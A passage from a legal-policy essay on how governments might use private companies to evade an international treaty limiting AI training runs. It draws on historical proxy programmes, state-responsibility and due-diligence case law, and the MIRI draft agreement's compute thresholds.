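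More clues appeared around 1930, when shipyards in Finland and Spain were building submarines that no government had ordered, from plans that came from the Netherlands. Observers suspected that these were prototypes for Germany. This account comes from *German U-Boats* (1939), the Auckland Star's summary of a Navy League magazine article by Maurice Prendergast. He was writing after war broke out, when the meaning of the clues had become obvious, but the submarines themselves were hard to hide. According to *Sale of Armaments*, a newspaper report, a US Senate hearing in 1934 received documentary evidence of German firms setting up munitions businesses in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland.

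Germany faced no penalty for IvS and benefited considerably from it. The navy tested new submarine types abroad and trained crews in Spain and Finland. In 1932 it opened a submarine school disguised as a school for anti-submarine warfare. Schuessler's *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919-1935* (1937) recounts that the government itself took over the secret rearmament after Hitler came to power in 1933. Germany launched its first new submarines in mid-June 1935, according to another transcript page from The Holocaust History Project. On 18 June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines.

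It is harder to judge how much of this Germany owed to IvS. Scherff treats Lohmann's activities as a foundation for the rapid construction that began in 1935. But both Scherff, a German general, and Schuessler, a naval captain, had reason to make the secret work look important. Schuessler explains in a preface, reproduced by The Holocaust History Project, that he wrote partly to honour the men who had worked against the treaty. Still, the prototypes and the short time between the end of the ban and the first launches suggest that IvS saved the navy years of work.

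### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. At about the same time, its leaders decided to rebuild their biological weapons programme around genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that they created in 1973 or 1974. It eventually employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people.

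Biopreparat had no private owners. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Soviet government set it up by decree, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On paper it belonged to a civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for it and its head held the rank of lieutenant general. FAS's *15th Main Directorate* describes a parallel military system of laboratories and test sites under the General Staff. Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's second most senior scientist, recalls in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part, including the KGB and the Academy of Sciences.

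Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the program's most important decisions. But he also finds that some of the pressure came from scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and they decided to "play the military card" to get genetic engineering accepted and funded. Similarly, an AI company that wanted to train above the limit could warn ministers that foreign developers were already cheating and offer to help the country keep up. Even insiders would then find it difficult to establish whether the government had used the company or the reverse.

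Other countries learned of Biopreparat's real work mainly from people who had worked on it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek confirmed this when he defected to the United States in 1992. Earlier, in 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk had killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation of the convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not inspect the site.

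In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and ordered an end to the offensive programme. Rather than punish Russia, Western governments helped convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian research. But Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia about continued weapons work in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Western experts had also been unable to visit the Defence Ministry's facilities. The documents remain classified, and Zilinskas reports that senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to describing the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

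### What failed in each case

A broader attribution rule directly addresses only failures of attribution, where other states know the important facts but the law still treats the work as private. It does not directly address failures of detection, where other states do not know the facts, or failures of enforcement, where they know or strongly suspect what is going on but do nothing effective about it.

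| | IvS | Biopreparat |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution under a narrow rule | Doubtful for ordinary design work, likely for the submarine in Cádiz | Clear |
| Detection | Partial: the payments were secret, but the submarines aroused suspicion | Poor until the defection in 1989 |
| Enforcement | None; Britain later accepted German submarines | An admission and an order to stop, but no penalty |
| Probable effect of a broader rule | Small, since the Allies did not act on what they knew | None |

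Even the narrowest attribution rule would have made Biopreparat's work Soviet conduct, because the state had created, funded and staffed it. The problem was that the civilian label concealed what the institutes were for, which no attribution rule could have revealed. Nor did the Biological Weapons Convention depend on attribution alone, since Article IV obliges each party to prevent biological weapons work anywhere on its territory, whoever does it. But the convention provides for no inspectors, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

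A broader rule might have had slightly more effect on IvS. Under a rule that counted subsidies, the Allies would not have needed to show who had directed which submarine. They would still have had to find the payments, overcome the treaty's silence on foreign design offices and be willing to confront Germany. By the late 1920s they lacked inspectors and apparently had little desire for a confrontation. Secret German files contained enough evidence for attribution, at least for the submarine in Cádiz, but it did not come out until after the Second World War.

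These cases do not show that narrow attribution is harmless. In the invented example, other states might see the loan, the public data centre and the purchase contract, and lack only evidence of an instruction. A broad rule would matter there because it would base responsibility on facts that outsiders can observe. Neither historical case closely matches this situation. Historians know about IvS largely because the Allies captured the navy's records, and about Biopreparat because its staff talked. A government that kept a capable firm at a distance and told it nothing in writing might have left no case for historians to study.

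### How far the existing rules reach

According to Diakonia's *For whose actions is the state responsible?*, control-based attribution exists to keep states from escaping responsibility by outsourcing illegal tasks. Even the narrow default therefore covers the simplest form of proxy development, in which a state secretly gives a company orders through an intermediary. A private contract between the ministry and the company cannot change that.

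A government that avoided giving instructions by making the company wholly dependent on it would risk having the company treated as a state organ, though this would be rare. In the 2007 Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice did not treat the Bosnian Serb army as an organ, despite its heavy reliance on support from Belgrade, because it found that the army's leaders had kept some real independence.

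The government could also become responsible later by adopting the company's conduct as its own. After militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that, on the evidence before it, the initial attack was not attributable to Iran. The continued occupation became Iran's conduct when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A government that took over a prohibited training run halfway through would be in a similar position. But a ministry that quietly used the finished model would probably not have adopted the run, and a ministry that had chosen to work through a proxy would have strong reason to keep that use quiet.

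All these replies face a problem of proof. Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, argues that under the effective control test, states that sponsor terrorism or international crimes will avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length. If a sponsor gives no instructions, there is nothing to prove, and if it does, the evidence is held by the two parties with the most reason to hide it. Even defectors may not know what the state ordered. Zilinskas notes that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about the highest decisions and picked up some of what they knew from unguarded remarks by military colleagues. An engineer who left an AI company might similarly know every detail of a run but not whether a minister had asked for it.

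International courts can make some allowance when direct evidence is hard to get. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, but it did not establish who had laid them. Circumstantial evidence may therefore be enough to show that a government knew about a prohibited training run, but not that it ordered the run.

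Eatwell rejects broadening the control test to the looser standard of overall control. She proposes instead to hold a state responsible for its own complicity, building on existing duties in humanitarian and human rights law not to encourage or facilitate certain acts. This suits the invented example well, because loans, chips and purchase guarantees are easier to document than instructions. It would not make the run an act of the state, so governments would have less reason to fear every tie to a company. But the duties she relies on concern matters such as war crimes, so an AI treaty would need its own duty against complicity. Its drafters would have to decide how much a government must have known about the company's plans, since ministers in the example would say they had expected an ordinary model.

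The lack of legal proof would protect a government less in politics than in court. Canfil observes that states readily blame suspected sponsors of cyber attacks without meeting a legal standard of proof, and that weaker evidence can still damage a sponsor's reputation. Rivals that suspected a government of using a firm for prohibited development could restrict chip exports or refuse further cooperation, which is often lawful without any finding of state responsibility. Weaker countries have fewer ways to punish a suspected violator and depend more on proving a breach.

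### What a government risks by using a proxy

A company that the government cannot openly direct may fail to deliver. Lohmann's submarine and aircraft projects mostly went well, but he also tried to grow his secret funds through commercial ventures. According to the CIA study, these included a method of raising sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, a scheme to make motor fuel from potatoes and a company meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes. The bacon company was bankrupt within about a year. The film company received more than $2.5 million, over twice its capital, and kept losing money. Only one auditor checked the funds, and he had no authority to question Lohmann's spending. Lohmann told his superiors about just one of his five grants to the film company.

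The project may also leak. A former director of the film company, who had resigned in disgust, told the newspaper about Lohmann's dealings. The private shareholders of Lohmann's bank were another danger, because his failed investments had reduced the value of their shares. The defence minister and the head of the navy resigned over the scandal. An AI company has many more people who might have a grievance, including engineers who move to competitors and investors who lose money. The government cannot easily discipline them without drawing attention to its interest in the company.

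A firm with other customers may sell them what it has learned. The German navy helped to pay for IvS's work on the submarine in Cádiz, but that work became the basis of a design that the Soviet Union built in large numbers. In January 1945 one of these Soviet submarines, S-13, sank the German transport ship Wilhelm Gustloff and killed thousands of people.

With AI, a government would also have to worry that the company might keep the model. A finished model is a set of files that can be copied easily, so the company could deliver one copy to the ministry and use another to speed up its own research. It could also refuse to hand over later versions unless the government paid more. The government would have no contract to enforce if it had avoided a written agreement about the run, and if it had signed one, suing would reveal its part in the run. The company would also know a secret that could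 damage the government, which might give it considerable bargaining power.

A sponsor can reduce these risks by supervising the firm more closely, but closer supervision makes the sponsor's involvement easier to prove. Canfil describes the same trade-off for hackers. More state support makes them more effective but strengthens the link the state wanted to hide. If a target is difficult enough, the state may do better to carry out the attack itself. He concludes that outsourcing makes sense in fewer situations than people usually assume. His conclusion rests on a theoretical model, not a count of cases. It may also apply less to AI, where a government often cannot do the work itself. The trade-off should be mildest for a company that wants the run for its own commercial reasons and needs little supervision.

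After the scandal, the German government chose closer supervision and set up a secret commission to approve all the armed forces' clandestine projects. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. The abuses stopped, and according to the CIA study, annual spending on illegal operations was $1.7 million in 1928 and $5.25 million in 1933. Until 1927 the navy had largely armed "behind the back of the Reich Government", as Scherff describes it, and ministers could say that they had not known. From then on, the commission's papers could have shown that a minister had approved the work.

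## Due diligence duties and the conduct they reward

In the invented case of a subsidised run, the government was not responsible under the narrow attribution rule because no official had ordered anything. Under a due diligence duty, it would be responsible for its own failure to stop the company. A government that had lent the money, supplied the chips and promised to buy the model would find it hard to claim it had no warning.

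A due diligence duty therefore covers much of what a narrow attribution rule misses, and a government cannot escape it by selling shares. But because the duty depends on what a government knew and could do, a government may prefer to know little and be able to do little.

### What the duty demands

The most detailed judicial account of such a duty concerns deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 inhabitants, wanted to sponsor a company but feared it could not pay for a serious accident. Its concerns led the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to issue an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

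The convention gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules. The chamber held that a state must do its utmost to secure compliance but is not automatically liable when a company breaks a rule. It reasoned that holding a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, but that excusing the state simply because private conduct is not its own would be unsatisfactory.

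How much a state must do depends partly on what it should have known. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, ties this to the vigilance expected of a good government, and adds that better technology raises the standard. A government that can see from grid data that one building uses as much electricity as a town should probably find out what the building is used for.

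The duty also becomes stricter as the risk grows. ITLOS considered exploring the seabed riskier than prospecting, and extracting minerals riskier still. A state must act on plausible signs of danger even if the scientific evidence is incomplete, and measures that once sufficed can become inadequate as knowledge advances. Under an AI treaty, inspecting only the largest data centres might be enough until companies learned to spread a prohibited run across many small ones.

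At least the precautionary part of the duty also depends on a state's capacity, so a country with a large technical agency has to do more than one with a handful of inspectors. ITLOS considered the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state actually has in the relevant field, and treated "developed" and "developing" as only rough guides to this.

Finally, a state must have adequate laws and enforce them. The chamber relied here on the 2010 Pulp Mills case, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river. There, the International Court of Justice required states to be vigilant in enforcing their rules, for example by monitoring private operators.

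The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to private companies' emissions in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which described the required standard of diligence as stringent. The court explained that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate a power company's emissions, so the emissions themselves need not be attributed to the state. Granting licences or subsidies for fossil fuels may be part of that failure. By analogy, the cheap loan and discounted chips in the invented example would be evidence against the government, even though they would not make the run the government's own act.

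The climate opinion concerns environmental harm, so it does not oblige states to supervise AI training. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have to regulate AI as a possible threat to human existence. It derives this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious dangers. The argument is respectable, but lawyers disagree about the principle's legal force. Even if the argument is correct, it does not set a size limit for training runs.

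The general law on due diligence may become clearer in a few years. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to its summary, *Due diligence in international law*. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings said a pivotal question is whether states have a general duty not to harm one another's rights and interests, or whether due diligence is only a standard for judging if they have met some other obligation.

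The Commission's members debated her first report in July 2026. One member, Oyarzábal, wanted more analysis of what a state "ought to have known" and of how the duty relates to complicity. He also warned against using environmental law as a template for all other fields. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already given up on the subject because it found no workable way to compare different fields. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore do well to write down what diligence requires instead of relying on the general concept.

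### Serbia and the killings at Srebrenica

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica in eastern Bosnia and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. In the Bosnian Genocide judgment of 2007, the International Court of Justice found that the killings were genocide. It did not attribute them to Serbia, although the Serbian government had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. The evidence did not show that the government had ordered the massacre or controlled the operation.

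The court also did not find Serbia complicit. Varga explains that the court would have had to be certain that Serbian leaders knew, when they gave their help, that genocide was about to happen or under way. The duty to prevent genocide has a lower threshold, and it was enough that Serbia was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger of genocide.

On that basis, the court held that Serbia had breached its duty. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders than any other government did, could hardly have overlooked the danger, and did nothing to prevent the massacre. In 1993 the court had already ordered it to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that an attempt to stop the massacre would have failed.

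Serbia nonetheless avoided paying compensation because of the same argument. The court would award compensation only if it was sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty, and the court was not. It ordered Serbia to punish genocide and hand over suspects to the Yugoslavia tribunal. For the failure to prevent the killings, the court gave Bosnia only a formal declaration that Serbia had broken the convention.

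One encouraging part of the judgment for a treaty on AI is that Bosnia won on prevention even though it could not prove that Serbia had given an instruction. Serbia held some of the evidence. It had blacked out passages in the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and the court did not order it to produce full copies. But Serbia's influence and the warning signs were documented, and that was enough to show a failure of prevention. Other states could similarly prove that a government had ignored a huge data centre, even if they never learned what a minister had told the company's chief executive.

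The denial of compensation is less encouraging, although the causal test might be easier to meet for AI. Serbia would have had to restrain an army in another country, whereas a government that licenses data centres and can cut off their electricity could almost certainly have stopped a large run on its own territory if it had known about it in time.

Deciding what a government should pay for is harder. A prohibited training run may shift the balance of power without causing any damage that a court can measure. Under the seabed convention, as ITLOS reads it, a sponsoring state is liable only if its own failure caused actual damage. Customary law does not generally require damage for a breach, and an AI treaty should follow that rule. Otherwise, a government that let a company train a forbidden model could argue that nobody had yet been harmed.

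### Objections to due diligence as a fallback

Lawyers who defend narrow attribution often argue that even when conduct is not attributed to a state, the state may still have breached a duty to protect. Varga thinks this offers too much reassurance. Her first objection is that duties to protect do not cover every case, especially outside a state's own territory. She suggests that this may be why the International Court of Justice relied on a rather novel test, Serbia's capacity to influence events in Bosnia. The objection has little force when a company trains its models at home, because the government plainly has power over its own territory, but it is more serious when the company trains them abroad.

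Her second objection is that a finding of carelessness can understate what a state did. A government that armed a militia and one that merely failed to police it may both breach the same duty. The difference affects the stigma of the breach and may affect the amount of reparation.

The case of the murdered mine superintendent in Mexico shows how much money can be at stake. Before that 1925 award, tribunals often treated a state's failure to prevent or punish a crime as implied complicity, and based damages on the harm the criminal had done. The United States claimed $25,000. The commission refused to treat Mexico "as if the Government had perpetrated the killing with its own hands", and awarded $12,000 for the failure to catch and punish the murderer. That is 48% of the claim, though nobody knows what the commission would have awarded for the killing itself.

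The commission was less lenient towards a government that knew of a planned crime and could have prevented it. It thought that presuming such a government complicit "may have some sound foundation". Later tribunals did not develop this distinction, but an AI treaty could. It might treat a government as careless if it overlooked a run, and as a participant if it knew of the run and let it continue.

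Varga proposes something similar for international law in general. She would add a rule against complicity that also covers deliberate failures to act, if the state intended to help. Where the state's contribution was indispensable, she would allow the conduct itself to be attributed to the state. The company in the invented example would not have started the run without public help, so under her proposal the run might count as the government's own conduct. The International Court of Justice has not accepted that test. Applying it would also require proof of what the company would have done alone. The company's internal budgets might show this, but outsiders would struggle to obtain them.

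Another reply is that a treaty can both forbid a state to conduct certain runs and oblige it to prevent anyone else from conducting them. Other states could then start with a finding of carelessness and still pursue the graver charge, that the state itself was behind the run, if a defector later produced the minister's instructions.

The treaty could also impose the same immediate consequences whether a government had carelessly allowed a prohibited run or secretly ordered it. Other countries would probably care more about the finished model than about compensation. If the treaty obliged the government to seize the model and stop anyone from using it, the government would lose the main benefit of the run in either case.

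### How governments might adapt

A government's duty of due diligence would not end if it sold its shares in an AI company. A government that sold them anyway, perhaps to raise money, would therefore have a reason to replace the lost influence with inspections or a licensing law.

Ministers may still prefer not to hear about a training run that they would then have to stop. Monitoring can produce evidence against the government, as it can under an attribution rule, but under a due diligence duty failing to monitor is itself a breach. Other states can often see whether a country has an inspectorate or requires companies to report large runs, so a government would gain little by having no monitoring system at all.

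A state could gain more from an inspection system that rarely finds anything. Inspectors might announce their visits months ahead, or accept a company's own figures for the size of its training runs. A warning to a junior inspector would probably count as a warning to the state, since the inspector is an official, but the other parties to the treaty would have to learn that someone had given it. Protecting whistleblowers who contact a treaty body directly would make it harder for the state to stay ignorant in this way.

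A government could also keep its inspectorate small and then plead a lack of expertise. This excuse would hardly be convincing from the United States or China, but it is more plausible from a country that hosts large foreign data centres and has few AI specialists of its own. The International Court of Justice restricted the excuse in its climate opinion, which held that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption from due diligence. Oyarzábal points to international cooperation as a way to help states that cannot meet the standard alone. For AI, this could mean lending them inspectors, which would also remove the excuse.

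**Legislating without enforcing.** Under the seabed convention, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage a company causes if the state has adopted laws and taken administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. This usefully gives governments a reason to legislate, but a statute is much easier to show to foreign diplomats than a record of enforcement. A government that wanted a training run to go ahead could pass a strict law, fine a few small companies for late paperwork and leave its national AI champion alone.

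Specific obligations are a partial remedy. ITLOS distinguished the general duty to ensure compliance from "direct obligations" that a sponsoring state has to meet whatever its company does, such as assisting the International Seabed Authority. Comparable obligations for AI might include licensing every data centre above a certain capacity, reporting chip imports and admitting foreign inspectors at short notice. Other states can check these more easily than they can judge whether a government did its best. Governments might meet only the listed obligations, so the general duty should remain alongside them.

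A state that secretly ordered the run has the most to gain from being found merely careless. It could admit that its inspectors were lax, dismiss one of them and promise reforms. A due diligence duty can still raise its expected loss. Suppose other states have a 10% chance of proving the order, and that proof would mean a loss of 100 for the government, in some unit of political and economic loss. Without the duty, its expected loss is 10. Suppose that under the duty a finding of carelessness means a loss of 20, and that there is a further 60% chance that other states can prove carelessness but not the order. The expected loss rises to 22.

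The result changes if the other states settle for the easier charge of carelessness and stop looking for the order. The government then faces a 70% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 14, which is still more than it faced without the duty. But if a finding of carelessness meant losing only 10, the expected loss would fall to 7, less than the government faced for the secret order without the duty. A lesser finding is therefore dangerous mainly when the penalty is very small and the finding replaces further investigation. Governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation, as Britain and France apparently did in the 1920s, might be glad to accept a lesser finding.

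Harm can still occur when a government meets its due diligence duties. In the seabed proceedings, some states argued that a sponsoring state should cover any damage its company could not pay for. ITLOS found no basis for this, so a loss may go uncompensated if the state did everything required of it. Similarly, a company might deceive a conscientious government and complete a prohibited training run. The model would then exist even though the government had breached no duty, which is the main reason to consider duties of result.

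### Companies that move abroad

ITLOS recognized that a mining company from a rich country might set up a subsidiary in a poor one in the hope of "less burdensome regulations and controls". To prevent the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", it held that rich and poor states have the same general duty. But it allowed the precautionary part of that duty to vary with a state's capabilities, so a company could still benefit from choosing a sponsor that knew little about mining.

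As another safeguard under the seabed convention, a company that has the nationality of one state but is controlled by another state or its nationals may need both states as sponsors. In practice, though, Nauru remained the only sponsor of a mining contractor that came to belong to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In 2025 that firm sought permission to mine from the United States, which never joined the convention. So equal duties among the parties do not help much if a company can find a capable government outside the treaty.

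AI companies can move a training run more easily than miners can move a mine, because they only need access to chips elsewhere. Chinese developers have done so because of American export controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips, so their employer did not have to import the chips into China. In November 2026, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

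The developers were looking for chips, not lenient safety rules, and the host countries had no treaty duty to stop them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how governments would behave under an AI treaty. It does show that the technical obstacles to relocation are modest, and that a country which controls the supply of chips may be better able to prevent it than the country hosting the data centre.

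A due diligence duty limited to each state's territory would fall on Malaysia in this example. Its officials could measure the building's electricity use but might not know what a foreign customer was training there. China would know the company far better and could order it to stop, but would have no duty to do so. Oyarzábal notes that the International Law Commission has yet to settle whether due diligence is fundamentally about territory. Human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate what their companies do abroad.

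Drafters could extend the duty to every company a state can influence, much as the International Court of Justice based Serbia's duty on influence in the Bosnian case. That would bring back part of the distancing problem. The court judged Serbia's influence by its political, military and financial links to the people who carried out the killings, and a government could reduce a duty based on such links by cutting them. Selling its shares in a company would not reduce a government's duty if the company trains its models on that government's territory, but it might if the company trains them in Malaysia.

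Nationality would be a safer basis. The seabed convention covers companies that have a state's nationality or that the state or its nationals effectively control. An AI treaty with similar wording would make China responsible for supervising a Chinese developer wherever it trained, even if the government had never owned a share. China's duty would continue even if the company reincorporated elsewhere, as long as Chinese nationals controlled it. Malaysia should have a duty as well, because China may want the training run to succeed.

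### The public-private line in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), the only treaty devoted to AI, requires parties to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 distinguishes between companies that act for a government and companies that act for themselves, and determines how much of the convention applies to each.

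| Activity | What a party owes under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| AI work by public authorities, or by private actors on their behalf | Apply the whole convention |
| AI work by other private actors | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or through "other appropriate measures" |
| Work related to protecting national security, whoever does it | No duty to apply the convention, though other international law still applies |
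| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Generally outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Outside the convention |

The first category is wider than attribution under general international law. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is an aid to understanding and not an authoritative interpretation, mentions companies working under contract with a public authority, and public procurement in general. A ministry that hired a company to build a system for assessing benefit claims would have to apply the convention to that work, whether or not anyone showed that the ministry controlled each step.

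For other private actors, a party need not pass a new law. Administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough, according to the explanatory report. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported.

This gives some governments a reason to leave AI work to private companies. A ministry could subsidise a company that already planned to build a system, rather than commission the system itself, and argue that the company was acting for itself. How much a government would gain depends on the declaration each party must make about how it will deal with private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, so it would gain nothing. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures"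 and could in principle reduce its obligations in this way. It would have little reason to fear a ruling against it, because the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

The convention is not yet in force. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and declared that it would cover private actors through its AI Act. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification and 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of more than three months. Even if four more signatories had ratified it at the end of October, it could not have entered into force before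 February 2027.

The convention's national security exemption would be a poor model for a treaty that limits training. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of what type of entity does the work. A training run that a private company carries out with military use in mind could therefore fall outside the convention, even though such a run is the kind most likely to alarm other countries. Most training could also be exempt because it would count as development of a system not yet available for use. A government that wanted to free a company's work from these obligations would gain more by calling the work a matter of national security than by selling its shares in the company.

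## Duties of result and clauses against evasion

A duty of result would put a government in breach even if a company had deceived its inspectors. The company's ownership would make no difference, so the government would gain no legal advantage by selling its shares or leaving the run to a private firm. The Outer Space Treaty may already impose such a duty on governments for the activities of private companies, although lawyers disagree about what it requires.

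### Private companies in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including private ones, and for "assuring" that these activities comply with the treaty. It was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in.

Most space lawyers follow the legal scholar Bin Cheng's interpretation, which Stotler (2025) sets out in *Interpretation as Creation*. Cheng thought the article contains two separate responsibilities, for the activities themselves and for assuring compliance. Many treaties contain the second responsibility, which usually amounts to due diligence. The first would be superfluous if it covered only conduct that general law already attributes to the state. He concluded that a state is directly responsible for any space activity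 it has the legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim to jurisdiction.

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, disagrees. He argues that "national activities" means activities of the nation, so a private launch counts only if the general rules attribute it to the state. On his reading, the state's duty for other private launches is to authorise and supervise them. According to space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), this would create a loophole: the duty to assure compliance covers only national activities, so purely private ones might not have to comply with the treaty at all. Commercial providers now account for about 70% of launches.

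Nelson expects the two readings to lead to similar outcomes. A state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids, and if it overlooked a company's weapons test on the Moon, other states would accuse it of failing to supervise. But if a company deceived a state that supervised it carefully, the state would be in breach on Cheng's reading and probably not on Schmeichel's. A hidden training run could easily raise the same problem, so an AI treaty should define "national activities" if it uses the phrase.

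The prevailing reading has not driven governments away from space companies. Stotler cites a Canadian law on remote-sensing satellites that may apply to Canadians anywhere in the world, and New Zealand's licences for launches overseas. NASA and the Pentagon have remained essential customers of the American space industry. This fits the earlier argument that governments have little reason to distance themselves from a company if doing so would not end their responsibility. The evidence is weak, though, because governments have rarely, if ever, had to answer for a private company's breach of the space treaty.

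### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with private conduct through domestic law. Article I lists what states must never do, such as developing or producing chemical weapons. Article VII obliges each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing any of these things and to make violations a crime. The article also bars a party from permitting such activities anywhere under its control. The United States implemented the convention through a 1998 statute and Commerce Department regulations.

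If a company secretly makes nerve gas, it commits a crime, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not treat the company's act as the government's. The government breaches the convention if it never passed a law against making such weapons, or if it knew about the company's factory and let it operate. Unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same prohibitions to public and private work, so a government cannot relax them by moving the work to a private company.

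Once the law is in place, though, Article VII leaves much the same uncertainty as a due diligence duty, because other states have to judge whether the government enforced the law seriously. Parties must also extend their criminal law to their nationals in other countries, but only to natural persons. If an AI treaty copied this wording, a developer's engineers could be prosecuted at home for a prohibited run in Malaysia without the company being prosecuted.

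### Article I of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed proposal for limiting AI development. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The proposal combines a ban on states' own conduct with a duty concerning everyone else's.

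The first half of Article I covers the state's own conduct. Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means". This obligation has no territorial limit, so it would cover a training run that a government commissioned in another country. Germany's submarine work in the Netherlands suggests that such cases are worth covering. The word "seek" also covers failed attempts. But the other parties would still have to show that the conduct was the state's. The draft has no attribution clause, and "by any means" is probably too vague to replace the general test of effective control.

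Under the other half, which covers companies, each party "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". A government has to pass a law to prohibit the development, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and has to do more to prevent it. The draft does not make clear whether those further efforts have to succeed.

There are good arguments that this is a duty of result. It covers "all" such development wherever the government has full legal power. In their notes, Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and that the agreement must also stop people from creating it by accident. A duty only to try to prevent this would not serve that purpose well.

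However, the International Court of Justice read similar words differently in the Bosnian Genocide case, holding that the duty to "prevent" genocide requires states to use all means reasonably available to them, but not to succeed. Even the word "ensure" might not create a duty of result, since the Seabed Disputes Chamber treated the "responsibility to ensure" compliance as a due diligence duty. The MIRI draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. This suggests the drafters thought even a diligent government could be taken by surprise, although the provision is also compatible with a duty of result that the government has already breached.

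A court could therefore reasonably treat the second half of Article I as a strict form of due diligence. Drafters who want a duty of result should state it outright:

> A Party breaches this treaty if a training run above the limit takes place within its jurisdiction, whatever measures it took to prevent the run.

### A breach defined by computing power

Nobody could prove before training that a model would be able to destroy humanity. The draft therefore uses the number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a substitute. It sets three thresholds:

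| Training | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run |
| A new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition makes an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition makes an exception |

Under Article II, a developer whose run exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove its intentions. Article IV forbids parties to carry out such runs or to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so.

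Under the wording above, the other parties in the running example would need to show only that the run took place, used more than 10²⁴ FLOP and was within the government's jurisdiction. The government's one-fifth stake, loan and defence contracts would be irrelevant to all three facts. Under the present wording, the other parties might also have to show that the government had permitted the run or failed to do enough to prevent it.

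The draft does not require governments to take over AI companies or their chips. Large data centres could remain privately owned if their owners accepted monitoring. The ban on owners' conduct would apply equally to ministries, foundations and pension funds, through the state where the data centre operated.

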